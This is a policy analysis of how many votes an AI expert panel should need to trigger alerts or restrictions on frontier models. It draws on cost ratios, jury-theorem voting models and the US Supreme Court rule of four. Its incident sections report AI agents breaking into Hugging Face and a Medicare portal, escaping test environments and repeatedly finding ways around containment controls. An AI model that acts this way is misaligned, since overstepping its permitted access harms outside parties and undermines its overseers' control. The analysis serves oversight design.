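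The main irreversible harm an evaluation could cause is a leak of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. The draft gives evaluators access to the weights and to the computers the model runs on. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model themselves, and the company could never get them back. The draft also lets the Commission make the company switch off any logging that would track the tests. This prevents the company from adjusting the model's behaviour to the tests, but it presumably also makes a leak harder to notice.

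An order restricting a model costs far more than any of this. Suppose a company with $33 billion in annual revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU, half of that from its leading model. Losing that model's EU sales would cost it roughly €250 million a month. Society would lose less, because many customers would switch to rivals, who would gain those sales. But the company can't recover the lost sales when the Commission lifts the order, and after a few months a newer model may have overtaken the restricted one.

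Restricting a model may also achieve less than it seems to. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down one model and are using a different one. That makes restricting a dangerous model less useful but does little to reduce the harm from restricting a safe one.

### Who noticed the breaches of 2026

Hugging Face was the first to notice when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. It found that the intruder had reached internal credentials, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained*. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had done it, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), and said so the next day, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*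 (2026).

Warning signs had been appearing inside OpenAI for ten weeks. In Willison's timeline, an agent in training first attacked one of the company's internal systems on 8 May, and by 26 May agents had found an indirect route to the internet. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the system, but within days the agents found new ways around its controls.

No outside expert could have seen any of this. At least one of the models was unreleased, so outsiders couldn't test it, and the evidence was in OpenAI's records. The EU's panel was only weeks old, and the AI Office could not yet demand documents. Even a rule letting a single panel member trigger a request would have made no difference.

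An earlier incident comes closer to being a missed warning. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act required. The report would have given experts a concrete reason to ask how OpenAI contained its agents, perhaps several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A lower threshold for alerts would not have fixed this, because the failure was in the reporting.

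Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. According to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, still complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

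In the Australian case, neither the company nor the victim noticed for about two months. On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier activity because of the Hugging Face breach. It told the government by email to a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the event, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The agency that runs the portal took another five days to tell Australia's signals intelligence service and 12 days to ask OpenAI for details.

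The known harm is modest. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Both sides said there was no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The government also had to examine three other systems that the model might have compromised, Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*.

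An expert panel could not have prevented this breach either, but it might have revealed it sooner. After July, it was clear that OpenAI's agents might have got into other systems too. If the Commission had asked OpenAI in early August the questions about containment breaches that it asked in October, and had set a deadline, the company might have had to report the Medicare breach in August instead of September. The Commission would then have had to tell Australia.

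On 18 September, Google announced a case much like Anthropic's, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test by guessing credentials that it treated as permitted in the test. Google and Anthropic each disclosed their own case, and the main harm reported is the access itself. Outside experts could have suspected that such tests were risky, but they couldn't have known that these had gone wrong before the companies announced it.

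The total damage from a breach overstates the harm of missing a warning, because an alert would have prevented only part of that damage. For the first breaches of 2026, that part was probably close to zero. It was larger once the Hugging Face breach had shown people what to look for.

### How often a model deserves an alert

Between May and September 2026, companies disclosed or regulators confirmed at least five episodes in which a model got into, or interacted with, outside systems without permission. Three were at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and one at Google. The rate depends on how many frontier models there were. Anthropic released new versions of its most capable model in April, June and November. If eight developers each released models at that pace, there were about 24 releases, and five episodes would mean roughly one release in five deserved an alert.

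Other choices give very different answers. If only the Hugging Face breach was serious enough, the answer is one in 24, or 4%. Counting only the three companies that reported episodes, with three releases each, gives five in nine, or 56%.

Even that range may be too narrow. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went looking after another one, so companies that haven't looked may have similar cases. The five episodes may also involve fewer than five models, and several of those models were still in training or testing, so releases are the wrong thing to count. A breach may show that a company ran a careless test, which justifies asking questions but doesn't prove that the model poses a risk at Union level. One in five is a usable starting point for a request for information. The rate is surely lower for a restriction, but these five cases can't show by how much.

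### What a delay costs

AI companies often object that investigations will slow them down. The best recent evidence on the effect of a delay comes from Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the training delay.

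If beneficial capabilities follow the same pattern, mistakenly restricting one company's model would do little to slow progress for the public, because other companies would carry on. By this estimate, a three-month delay would set progress back by about five days. But a justified restriction would also give the world only about five days before somebody else built a model with the same abilities. Restricting one model makes sense when the danger is specific to that model, for example because it has poor safeguards or tends to escape its test environment, but it does little about a danger that every frontier model will soon share.

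The forecast comes from a model of AI progress, not from observation, and it concerns a delay in training, whereas an order under the AI Act would usually affect a model that already exists. Anthropic was in a close race and still judged that better security was worth a six-week delay, so a delay of that length can't be ruinous. But Anthropic chose the timing itself, and its existing models stayed on sale.

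### When alarms stop working

The main argument against a low threshold is that false alarms weaken the true ones, partly by using up staff time. Ten false alarms a year would take about 150 of the unit's 1,600 person-weeks if each led to a request for information, and 600, more than a third, if each led to a full evaluation. The same specialists may also have to follow up reports from the AI Office's complaint and whistleblower channels.

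People also start to ignore warnings when too many are false. Hospitals have measured this problem more thoroughly than most fields, because patient monitors sound an alarm whenever a reading looks abnormal. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms over 31 days in five intensive care units with 461 patients. They checked 12,671 of the irregular-heartbeat alarms and found that 89% were false.

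Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses for *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had recently heard more alarms that needed no action. This pattern is consistent with the earlier alarms causing the delay, but the study could not prove that they did.

A panel's alert is more like the written reminders that doctors see on a patient's electronic record. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) found that doctors became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats.

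An AI regulator would receive only a few alerts a year, each with written reasons, so the effect should be much weaker than in a hospital. The finding about repeats is probably the most applicable to AI. If the same 20 experts sent a similar warning about every new model, officials would learn to expect it and might pay no more attention to the warning that mattered than to the rest.

### The ratio of the two costs

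To compare the two errors, let H be the average harm from a dangerous model that nobody examines, and a the share of that harm which the step in question would prevent. Missing a warning then costs M = a × H. A false alarm has a direct cost F, and it also makes the regulator a little less likely to act on the next justified alert. If that probability falls by d, the loss is d × M. The ratio of the two costs is therefore

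R = M / (F + d × M).

Under the formula, the ratio R can never exceed 1/d, however large the possible harm, so the risk of catastrophe can't justify an unlimited number of alerts. Greater possible harm makes a justified alert more valuable, but it also increases the damage done when false alarms lead people to ignore one. If each false alarm lowers the chance of action on the next justified alert by two percentage points, a missed warning can never count for more than 50 false alarms.

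The low value for H, €10 million, is a guess at the cost of a breach like those of 2026. The middle value, €1 billion, is roughly the expected cost per dangerous model if one in ten caused an attack on the scale of NotPetya, a 2017 malware attack. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. The high value, €100 billion, corresponds to a 1% chance of a €10 trillion catastrophe.

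In the middle case, the expected direct cost of a request is €200,000, made up of the €150,000 from the first table and €50,000 for the one-in-ten chance that the request leads to a €500,000 evaluation. Restrictions last six months in the low case, three in the middle and one in the high. The share of harm prevented by a restriction is set low because the breaches of 2026 happened in training or testing, where an order to stop sales would have changed little.

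| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if nobody examines a dangerous model (H) | €10 million | €1 billion | €100 billion |
| Fall in the chance of action on the next justified alert (d) | 10 points | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| **Request for information** | | | |
| Share of harm prevented (a) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Direct cost of a false alarm (F) | €1 million | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| Cost ratio (R) | 0.5 | 45 | 200 |
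| **Market restriction** | | | |
| Share of harm prevented (a) | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| Direct cost of a false alarm (F) | €1.5 billion | €750 million | €250 million |
| Cost ratio (R) | 0.0003 | 0.4 | 100 |

In the middle case, missing a warning is as bad as sending 45 needless requests for information, but a needless restriction is two and a half times as bad as failing to restrict a dangerous model. The same experts with the same doubts could therefore reasonably want a low threshold for requesting information and a high one for restricting a model. Only people who expect catastrophic harm would set nearly the same threshold for both. Someone who expects nothing worse than the breaches of 2026 would find even a request hard to justify.

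Using the middle figures, doubling the direct cost of a request lowers its ratio only from 45 to 42, but doubling the loss of credibility lowers it to 24, so preventing badly argued alerts matters more than reducing paperwork. For restrictions, what matters most is how quickly the Commission can review and lift a mistaken order. If it took one month instead of three, the ratio would rise from 0.4 to about 1.2, and failing to restrict a dangerous model would become the worse mistake.

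## Calculating how many votes should be enough

Some panels of 60 should send a warning on 13 votes and others should wait for 30, even if a missed warning would do the same harm. The right threshold depends on how often the panel's members recognise a dangerous model and how often they suspect a safe one. How much worse a missed warning is than a false one matters less than one might expect, except on a panel whose members tend to think alike.

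### Deriving the threshold

A panel of n members votes on whether to send an alert about a model. Each member backs the alert with probability p if the model is dangerous and with a smaller probability q if it is not. Before the vote, the chance that the model is dangerous is r. A missed warning does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, which includes the loss of credibility, so M/F is the ratio R estimated earlier. We assume for now that members make their mistakes independently.

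Suppose that exactly s members back the alert and n − s do not. The probability of that pattern of votes is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ if the model is dangerous and qˢ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˢ if it is safe. Sending the alert is worthwhile if the expected cost of silence is at least as large as the expected cost of a false alarm:

r × M × pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ ≥ (1 − r) × F × qˢ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˢ

Rearranging puts the votes on one side and everything else on the other:

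(p/q)ˢ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻ˢ ≥ F(1 − r)/(Mr)

Each vote for the alert multiplies the odds of danger by p/q, which is more than one, and each missing vote multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is less than one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and solving for s gives the threshold. The best k is the smallest whole number at or above

[ln(F(1 − r)/(Mr)) + n × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] / ln(p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))).

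*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) gives the same rule for a committee that accepts or rejects proposals, and describes it as the classical result for independent members. An alert fits this set-up if we treat a dangerous model as a proposal that the panel should accept.

M and F appear only in the term that doesn't contain n, so multiplying M/F by 200 lowers the threshold by the same number of votes whether the panel has 20 members or 600. That number is ln 200 (about 5.3) divided by the logarithm in the formula's denominator. This logarithm measures how much one member's vote reveals, so changing M/F moves the threshold less when members are more accurate.

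### Three imaginary panels

The three panels below are hypothetical, because nobody has measured p or q for a panel of AI experts. They assume that 2% of models are dangerous, which is below the 4% to 56% suggested by the breaches of 2026. The lower figure makes the formula less likely to recommend an alert. A cost ratio of 200 is the high estimate for a request for information.

| Panel | p | q | Threshold if M/F = 1 | Threshold if M/F = 200 |
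|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy: 60 members, few of whom can see the danger | 0.4 | 0.1 | 16 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Balanced: 60 members, good at recognising both dangerous and safe models | 0.8 | 0.2 | 32 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Bloc: 60 members who vote as five blocs of 12 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 of 5 blocs | 2 of 5 blocs |

The thresholds in the last column don't depend on the unusually low r and high cost ratio. The formula gives the same three thresholds with the earlier middle estimates (a danger rate of one in five and a cost ratio of 45).

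On the patchy panel, a dangerous model gets 24 votes on average and a safe one gets six. If this panel considers 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, a majority rule catches about 4% of the dangerous ones, or roughly one. A one-third rule catches about 88%, or 18. The 13-vote rule catches practically all 20 and raises false alarms on about 0.6% of the safe models, or six of them. More than three quarters of its alerts are therefore justified.

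The harm from a missed warning does little to explain the low threshold on this panel. Even if a missed warning were no more harmful than a false alarm, 16 votes would be enough, still well under a third of the panel. Making a missed warning 200 times as harmful as a false alarm lowers the threshold by only three votes.

With the balanced panel, by contrast, the same rise in costs lowers the threshold only from 32 votes to 30. Its members miss a dangerous model as rarely as they suspect a safe one, so half the panel is a natural dividing line. A threshold of 30 out of 60 is one vote short of a majority, which is too small a difference to justify campaigning for a minority trigger.

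The same vote can mean opposite things on the two panels. Suppose 20 members back an alert and 40 do not. On the patchy panel, the model then has a 99.95% chance of being dangerous. On the balanced panel, 48 members would normally back an alert about a dangerous model, so a vote of 20 makes it almost certain that the model is safe. A drafter who argues for a one-third rule only because missed warnings are terrible has left out the deciding fact, which is what kind of panel is voting.

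Costs make more difference on the bloc panel. The threshold again moves by about two votes, but each vote now belongs to a bloc of 12 members. The threshold falls from four blocs (48 members) to two (24 members). Any threshold from 13 to 24 members has the same effect as 24, because one bloc can't reach it alone and two can. The EU panel's one-third rule would need two blocs, and its majority rule would need three.

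The case for two blocs over three is weak, though. A two-bloc rule catches 99% of dangerous models but raises false alarms about 26% of safe ones, while a three-bloc rule catches 94% and raises false alarms about 6%. At a cost ratio of 200, the total cost of errors differs by less than 2% between the two rules, so little is lost by choosing three blocs, which is majority rule on this panel, for other reasons. Below a ratio of 196, the formula itself gives three.

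### When majority rule fails

The accuracy argument for majority rule rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, which supports majority rule most strongly in large groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

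The patchy panel's high accuracy offers little reassurance. Its members are right about 89% of the time, because nearly all models are safe and they usually recognise a safe one. A majority vote is right about 98% of the time, but it reaches that accuracy by hardly ever sending an alert, so nearly all its mistakes are dangerous models it missed.

*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to the theorem's single measure of accuracy. Someone watching for a predator can flee when there is none or fail to flee when there is one, and may be much better at avoiding one error than the other. The paper shows that a large group can avoid both errors only if the share of votes it requires lies between q and p. If the required share is above p, a larger group is worse at detecting danger, because the share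 of members who notice it tends to be closer to p and so is less likely to reach the required level.

On the patchy panel that range runs from 10% to 40%, so a one-third rule falls inside it and a majority rule falls outside. Near the upper limit, small changes in p make a large difference. With q unchanged, a majority rule on a panel of 60 catches 4% of dangerous models if p is 0.4, about 45% if p is 0.5 and about 93% if p is 0.6. A one-third rule also misses many dangerous models when p is lower. If p were 0.3, a rule of 20 votes would catch only about a third of them, while a rule of 13 would still catch about 94%.

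Leaving aside the costs and the danger rate, the formula also puts the best threshold below half the votes if members are more likely to miss a dangerous model than to suspect a safe one, and above half if the reverse is true. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) proved a version of this for firms choosing projects. In their model, majority rule is best when the two errors are equally likely and a project picked at random would break even.

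Sah and Stiglitz also found that when members' two error rates are equal, the best rule gets closer to a majority as the committee grows or its members improve. This is why the balanced panel, with sixty independent members, needs half its votes, whereas the bloc panel, with five blocs of the same quality as those members, needs two fifths or four fifths, depending on how serious each kind of error is.

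A real panel may resemble the balanced one when a danger shows up plainly in published tests. But for a new cyberattack technique or a subtle sign that a model hides what it does, most members will probably lack the necessary expertise or evidence, and p could easily be below a half. A body that watches for unfamiliar dangers should expect this. Members of the EU panel are in the same position when they have seen only public information.

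### Specialists and generalists

In the patchy panel, every member is equally likely to notice a danger, which is not true of most expert bodies. Suppose instead that 20 of the 60 members are specialists who notice the danger 90% of the time, while the other 40 notice it only 15% of the time. Each member suspects a safe model 10% of the time. The average p is still 0.4, but the specialists, a third of the panel, now supply most of the information.

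The best rule would then count some votes for more than others. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out the general rule for a committee of fixed size choosing between two options. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give their own proof, in which each member's weight is

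w = ln(p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))),

using that member's own p and q. This is the logarithm at the bottom of the threshold formula. A specialist in the example has a weight of ln 81, about 4.4, and a generalist about 0.46. One specialist's vote should therefore count for as much as nine and a half generalists' votes. A member who is as likely to suspect a safe model as a dangerous one should have no weight at all.

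Few regulators would write such weights into law. As Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich point out, whoever sets a rule before knowing who will sit on the committee will probably treat all members alike. The weights would also have to change with the subject, since a specialist in biological weapons may be a generalist on cyberattacks. And somebody would have to decide how good each expert is. A low threshold is a crude substitute. It lets a group the size of the specialist minority act without anyone certifying who the specialists are, but it also gives 20 generalists the same power.

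If members judge one another's expertise accurately, discussion before the vote can partly serve the same purpose. The generalists learn what worries the specialists, which raises p and therefore the right threshold. But discussion also makes the members' errors less independent.

### When experts make the same mistakes

Under majority rule, the balanced panel would miss about one dangerous model in five million, although each member misses one in five. No committee is that accurate, because real experts do not make their mistakes independently.

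A secret ballot doesn't solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistake because something has influenced them all. They may have read the same evidence, learned the same methods or worked under the same conditions. Sixty AI experts who rely on a company's own safety report will probably all miss whatever it leaves out.

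If we treat the shared evidence as given, the members' remaining errors may be independent, as the theorem requires. But if that evidence is misleading, most members are more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the theorem's other assumption, competence. The encyclopedia calls this a tension between independence and competence, and says the two assumptions are almost never justified together. It concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable, but that no group becomes infallible by growing.

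Doctors' readings of X-rays are consistent with this. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* reports that pooling radiologists' judgements found more true cases and produced fewer false alarms, so that groups outperformed even their best member. But the gains levelled off at about nine readers, which suggests that the last 50 members of a panel of 60 add much less than the first ten. This doesn't measure how much the readers' errors overlap, because some levelling off would happen with independent readers too.

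Li and Hai put the shared errors into the model directly. Each member's judgement has a common part, which is the same for everybody, and a private part. The correlation ρ measures how large the common part is, from zero for independent members to nearly one for members who are copies of each other. Adding members averages out the private errors but leaves the common one untouched. In a very large committee, the error rate of a majority settles at

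Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and p is the chance that a single member is right. For members who are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, this comes to 14%. An unlimited number of such people would do only moderately better than one of them, who errs 20% of the time.

Li and Hai gathered evidence from 28 language models, which can vote thousands of times on questions with known answers. The models cast 174,384 votes on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Openly available models from different families had average correlations of about 0.6. When the same model voted several times, the typical correlation was close to one, so the extra votes added almost no information. Human experts may be more varied than language models, but they also read each other's papers, and nobody has a comparable figure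 for them.

Correlation between members makes the ratio M/F much more important. If the members of the patchy panel have a moderate correlation of 0.3, the best threshold under Li and Hai's formula for large committees is around 40 votes when M/F is 1 and around five when it is 200, compared with 16 and 13 for independent members. The panel learns less about the model from a vote count when its members think alike, so the consequences of being wrong have more influence on what it should do.

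A fixed threshold also performs worse. With that correlation, the 13-vote rule would catch roughly 77% of dangerous models instead of 99.9%, and would raise false alarms about roughly 14% of safe ones. Majority rule would catch about a third of dangerous models, up from 4%, because when one member notices a danger, the others are now more likely to notice it too.

Li and Hai show that a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence than eight votes out of nine if members' errors are more correlated when the right answer is no. This could happen on an AI panel if a striking but misleading demonstration frightened everybody at once. A few holdouts would at least show that members had looked at the model separately.

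It is less clear whether all this is worth modelling in practice. Li and Hai estimated each language model's error rates on half of the questions and tested different thresholds on the other half, with committees of three to nine members. On their scale, majority rule had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold from the costs and error rates, while assuming independence, cut this to 52.50. Allowing for correlation cut it to 50.77, so about four fifths of the improvement came from the simpler formula that assumes independence.

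The simple formula behind that result used each model's measured error rates as well as the costs, so the result doesn't show whether costs alone justify moving away from a majority. The committees were also small, and a shift of one or two votes matters far more among seven members than among 60.

### When the threshold changes the votes

The calculation so far assumes that p and q stay the same whatever the threshold. In practice, members know the rule and may vote differently because of it. This effect was central to the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's work on juries in the 1990s, which included *Convicting the Innocent*, a paper on unanimous verdicts.

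The argument is that a careful member should consider what would be true if her vote decided the outcome, which happens only when the others are exactly one vote short. On the patchy panel under majority rule, a member who sees no danger can change the result only when 30 of the other 59 have backed the alert. A safe model gets about six votes, so 30 would be overwhelming evidence of danger, and she should vote for the alert despite her own opinion. If everybody reasons this way, they all vote yes and the regulator learns nothing from the count.

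A threshold that is too low creates the opposite problem. If five votes were enough on the same panel, a member who suspected danger would change the outcome only when exactly four others voted to investigate. A safe model usually gets more than five votes out of 60, so a total of five would suggest the model is safe, and she should withhold her vote despite her suspicion. A lower threshold may therefore produce fewer extra warnings than the formula predicts.

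When 13 votes are needed to send a warning, members do best by voting for what they believe. A member who suspects danger and imagines 12 others agreeing puts the chance of danger at about 0.7%. Missing a warning is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, so any chance above 0.5% justifies sending one. A member who sees no danger and imagines the same 12 votes puts the chance at about 0.1%, which is too low, and should vote no.

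Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich report an earlier proof by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks that, when members are equally able, honest voting is rational if and only if the threshold is the best one. They then show that when members differ in ability, honest voting is rational only if the threshold is the best one for equal votes. Even that threshold may not be enough, because some of the least able members may still help the panel by voting against their own opinion.

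In one of their examples, a committee has an expert who is always right and two colleagues who are right more often than not. Majority rule is the best rule that counts everyone equally. But if one colleague always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out and the expert decides. Generalists on an AI panel could similarly leave decisions to the experts by abstaining on subjects they don't understand. This wouldn't work where an abstention counts as a no, because abstaining would then have the same effect as voting against an investigation.

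The theory makes the strong assumption that voters know everyone's error rates, agree on the costs and believe the others will vote honestly. Sah and Stiglitz found that honest voting can be best at every threshold, but they considered only members whose votes depend on what they see, which excludes the member who always votes yes. Their condition also requires each member to back an alert about a dangerous model at least half the time, and the members of the patchy panel do so less often than that.

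In the simple jury models, strategic voting makes unanimity worse than majority rule at avoiding both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* responds by adding mistrials and communication between jurors to these models. Members of an expert panel also talk before they vote and can usually ask for more evidence, so they have less need to guess what the others know than jurors who vote without talking. Finding out how far real judges adjust their votes to a threshold requires evidence from courts.

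Members of an AI panel who think that an alert will do a company serious harm will probably want more proof before they support one, which lowers both p and q. Members who know that an alert only starts an inquiry may support it on a hunch, which raises both. Drafters who change what an alert leads to should therefore recalculate the threshold, because members will probably vote differently.

### A cheap look before the verdict

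No threshold removes the trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms, but splitting the decision into two votes eases it, provided the panel learns something between them.

Sah and Stiglitz studied this in what they call a hierarchy, where each level examines only the projects that the level below has approved. It reaches the same final decisions as a committee that requires unanimity, but it needs fewer evaluations because nobody evaluates a project that a lower level has rejected. This advantage grows as evaluations become more expensive. The main drawback is delay, since the levels work one after another. A hierarchy also loses good projects at every level. For an AI panel, that means losing warnings, so the early levels need to be easy to pass.

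The bloc panel can show how much difference this makes. Suppose that two blocs can trigger a €500,000 evaluation of a model, and that all five blocs then vote on whether to restrict it. The evaluation raises each bloc's accuracy from 80% to 95%, and each bloc's mistakes after the evaluation are unrelated to its earlier ones. As in the earlier middle estimates, failing to restrict a dangerous model costs €300 million and restricting a safe one costs €750 million. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous.

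| Rule | Evaluations | Dangerous models missed | Safe models restricted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote without an evaluation, five blocs needed | 0 | 13.4 | 0.3 | €4.3 billion |
| Evaluate every model, then four blocs needed | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.03 | €660 million |
| Two blocs trigger an evaluation, then three decide | 277 | 0.2 | 0.3 | €410 million |

The first two rows use the best threshold for a single vote, so no other single-vote rule would do better in this example. Without an evaluation, the panel must require unanimity to avoid serious mistakes about safe models, so it misses two thirds of the dangerous ones. Evaluating every model solves that problem, but nearly three quarters of the evaluations go to models that at most one bloc suspects. The two-stage rule sends a little over a quarter of models for evaluation and still catches 99% of the dangerous ones.

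The two-stage rule would also suit a small regulator better. If there are 24 releases a year and each evaluation takes 60 person-weeks, as estimated earlier, evaluating every model would take about 90% of the AI Office's specialist time, compared with about a quarter under the two-stage rule.

All of the two-stage rule's advantage comes from what the evaluation reveals. If it revealed nothing, each bloc would vote as it had before, and the rule would give the same results as an ordinary majority vote, with the added cost of the evaluations. Part of the advantage is also lost if the experts misread the evaluation for the same reason they misjudged the model. Outside testers, or access to a company's internal records, would do more to prevent this than rereading the company's own report.

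A simple majority may not be strict enough for the verdict either. Requiring four blocs to agree before restricting a model would lower the total cost in the example from €410 million to about €320 million. If the evaluation raised the blocs' accuracy only to 90%, the majority verdict would restrict about two safe models and the total would be €1.9 billion, more than the cost of evaluating every model and then requiring four blocs. Requiring four blocs after a two-bloc trigger would reduce the total to about €750 million, again the cheapest of the three options. Because an easy trigger leads to verdicts on more safe models, it is a reason to be more careful about the verdict.

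## How four of nine justices can bring a case before the US Supreme Court

Four of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court can make the Court hear a case, although it takes five to decide one. This rule of four is probably the best-known minority trigger, and the justices have argued for decades about what the other five may do once four have used it. The threshold is one vote short of a majority. The same share of a 60-member panel would be 27 members, whereas the EU panel's one-third rule for requests corresponds to three justices.

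### From petition to decision

The loser of a case in a federal appeals court or a state's highest court can file a petition for certiorari, asking the Supreme Court to review the decision. The Court can refuse almost any petition without giving reasons. It received 3,856 filings in the term that began in October 2024, according to Dallas Express' *Path to Supreme Court Narrows as Petitions Drop 56% Since 2006* (2026). In May 2026 an unofficial website, Supreme Court Case Tracker, listed 71 cases for the following term, so the Court hears roughly one in 50 of the cases people bring to it.

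Law clerks read the petitions first. Most justices pool their clerks, and one clerk writes a memo on each petition for the whole pool. The Chief Justice then lists the petitions that seem worth discussing, and any justice can add to the list (Palmer, Montgomery and colleagues, *A Rule of Four?*). The Court refuses the rest without a vote. For about 70% of filings in the early 1980s, no justice asked for a discussion, according to Hellman's *Case Selection in the Burger Court* (1985). By about 2000, the justices were voting on fewer than 15%, one of them reported in *Workways of the United States Supreme Court*.

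The justices vote on the listed petitions at a private conference. If at least four want to hear a case, the Court grants certiorari. Both sides then file full briefs, their lawyers normally argue before the justices, and a majority decides who wins.

The clerks may screen out more cases than the justices intended. ABA Journal's *Cert Pool Clerks Getting Stingier While Docket Shrinks, Study Says* reports that they recommended review in 2.5% of cases in the 1984 and 1985 terms, when six justices used the pool, but in only 1.4% in the 1991 and 1992 terms, when eight did. One theory is that clerks fear looking foolish if the Court later drops a case they recommended. Weaker petitions could also explain the fall, since SCOTUSblog notes that people who can't afford the court fees file most petitions and succeed far less often. Still, whoever drafts an AI panel's alerts will have a similar motive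 for caution, because they are more likely to be blamed for a false alarm than for a missed warning.

The justices use different thresholds for different steps. *The Rise and Fall of the Self-Regulatory Court* describes voting rules that require three to six votes, and a single justice can get a petition discussed.

| Step | Justices needed |
|---|---|
| Put a petition on the list for discussion | 1 |
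| Hold a petition until the Court has decided a similar case | 3 |
| Hear a case | 4 |
| Decide a case after hearing it | 5 |
| Stay (postpone) an execution | 5 |
| Reverse a lower court without full briefs or argument | 6 |

The number of votes required mostly rises with the damage a mistake could do. Reversing a lower court without a hearing takes more votes than reversing it after one, which makes sense because the justices know less about the case. Staying an execution takes more votes than this pattern would suggest, since a mistaken stay only delays the execution, while a mistaken refusal can't be corrected.

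### An assurance to Congress

Congress first let the justices choose some of their cases in 1891, after the backlog had at one point passed 1,800, according to Vladeck's *1. The Rule of Four*. The Judiciary Act of 1925 extended that choice to most appeals. Some members of Congress worried that the Court would use it to avoid difficult or delicate issues, so several justices testified about how they chose cases.

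Willis Van Devanter told Congress that the Court always took a case when four justices wanted it and sometimes when only three did, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Supreme Court's Rule of Four*. Louis Brandeis could not remember the Court refusing a case that four had supported. These accounts eased some of the worries, and the bill passed by a large margin. The rule of four helped the Court get its new discretion by assuring Congress that a majority could not simply ignore awkward cases.

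Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote in 1937 that if two or three justices felt strongly about hearing a case, the others frequently gave way. Four votes later became a firm minimum, but in the early 1970s some justices began to cast "join-3" votes, which count in favour of hearing a case only if three colleagues want to hear it. Palmer and colleagues found that 17% of the cases decided in the 1984 and 1985 terms had been accepted on three full votes plus a join-3 vote.

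The rule is still a custom. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Decisions Without a Majority* (2026) points out that it does not appear in the Constitution, any federal statute, or the Court's published rules. But the testimony of the 1920s gives it some protection, because some later justices concluded that they would have to inform Congress before making a major change.

### Whether four should become five

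Justice John Paul Stevens tried in the 1970s to persuade his colleagues to require five votes, and he argued for the change publicly in a 1983 article, *The Life Span of a Judge-Made Rule*. He thought the rule of four gave the Court more cases than it could handle well, and suggested that the rule might have become "a luxury we can no longer afford". Hellman cites his finding that a substantial proportion of the cases heard had received only the minimum four votes. Justice William Brennan had counted the votes for the 1972 term and found that about 60% of the cases granted had the support of only four or five justices, while 9% had the support of all nine. Requiring five votes could therefore have removed a good part of the docket.

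Brennan, a liberal, and William Rehnquist, a conservative, defended the rule in a joint memo to their colleagues in 1984. They pointed out that justices give each petition limited time and may vote against it for reasons they don't state. Such a vote is weak evidence that a case is unimportant, so letting four justices who feel strongly go ahead does little harm. Brennan added in 1986 that a hearing gives the four a chance to change a fifth justice's mind. Stevens granted that the rule gives each justice a stronger voice and makes the Court more likely to hear an unpopular litigant.

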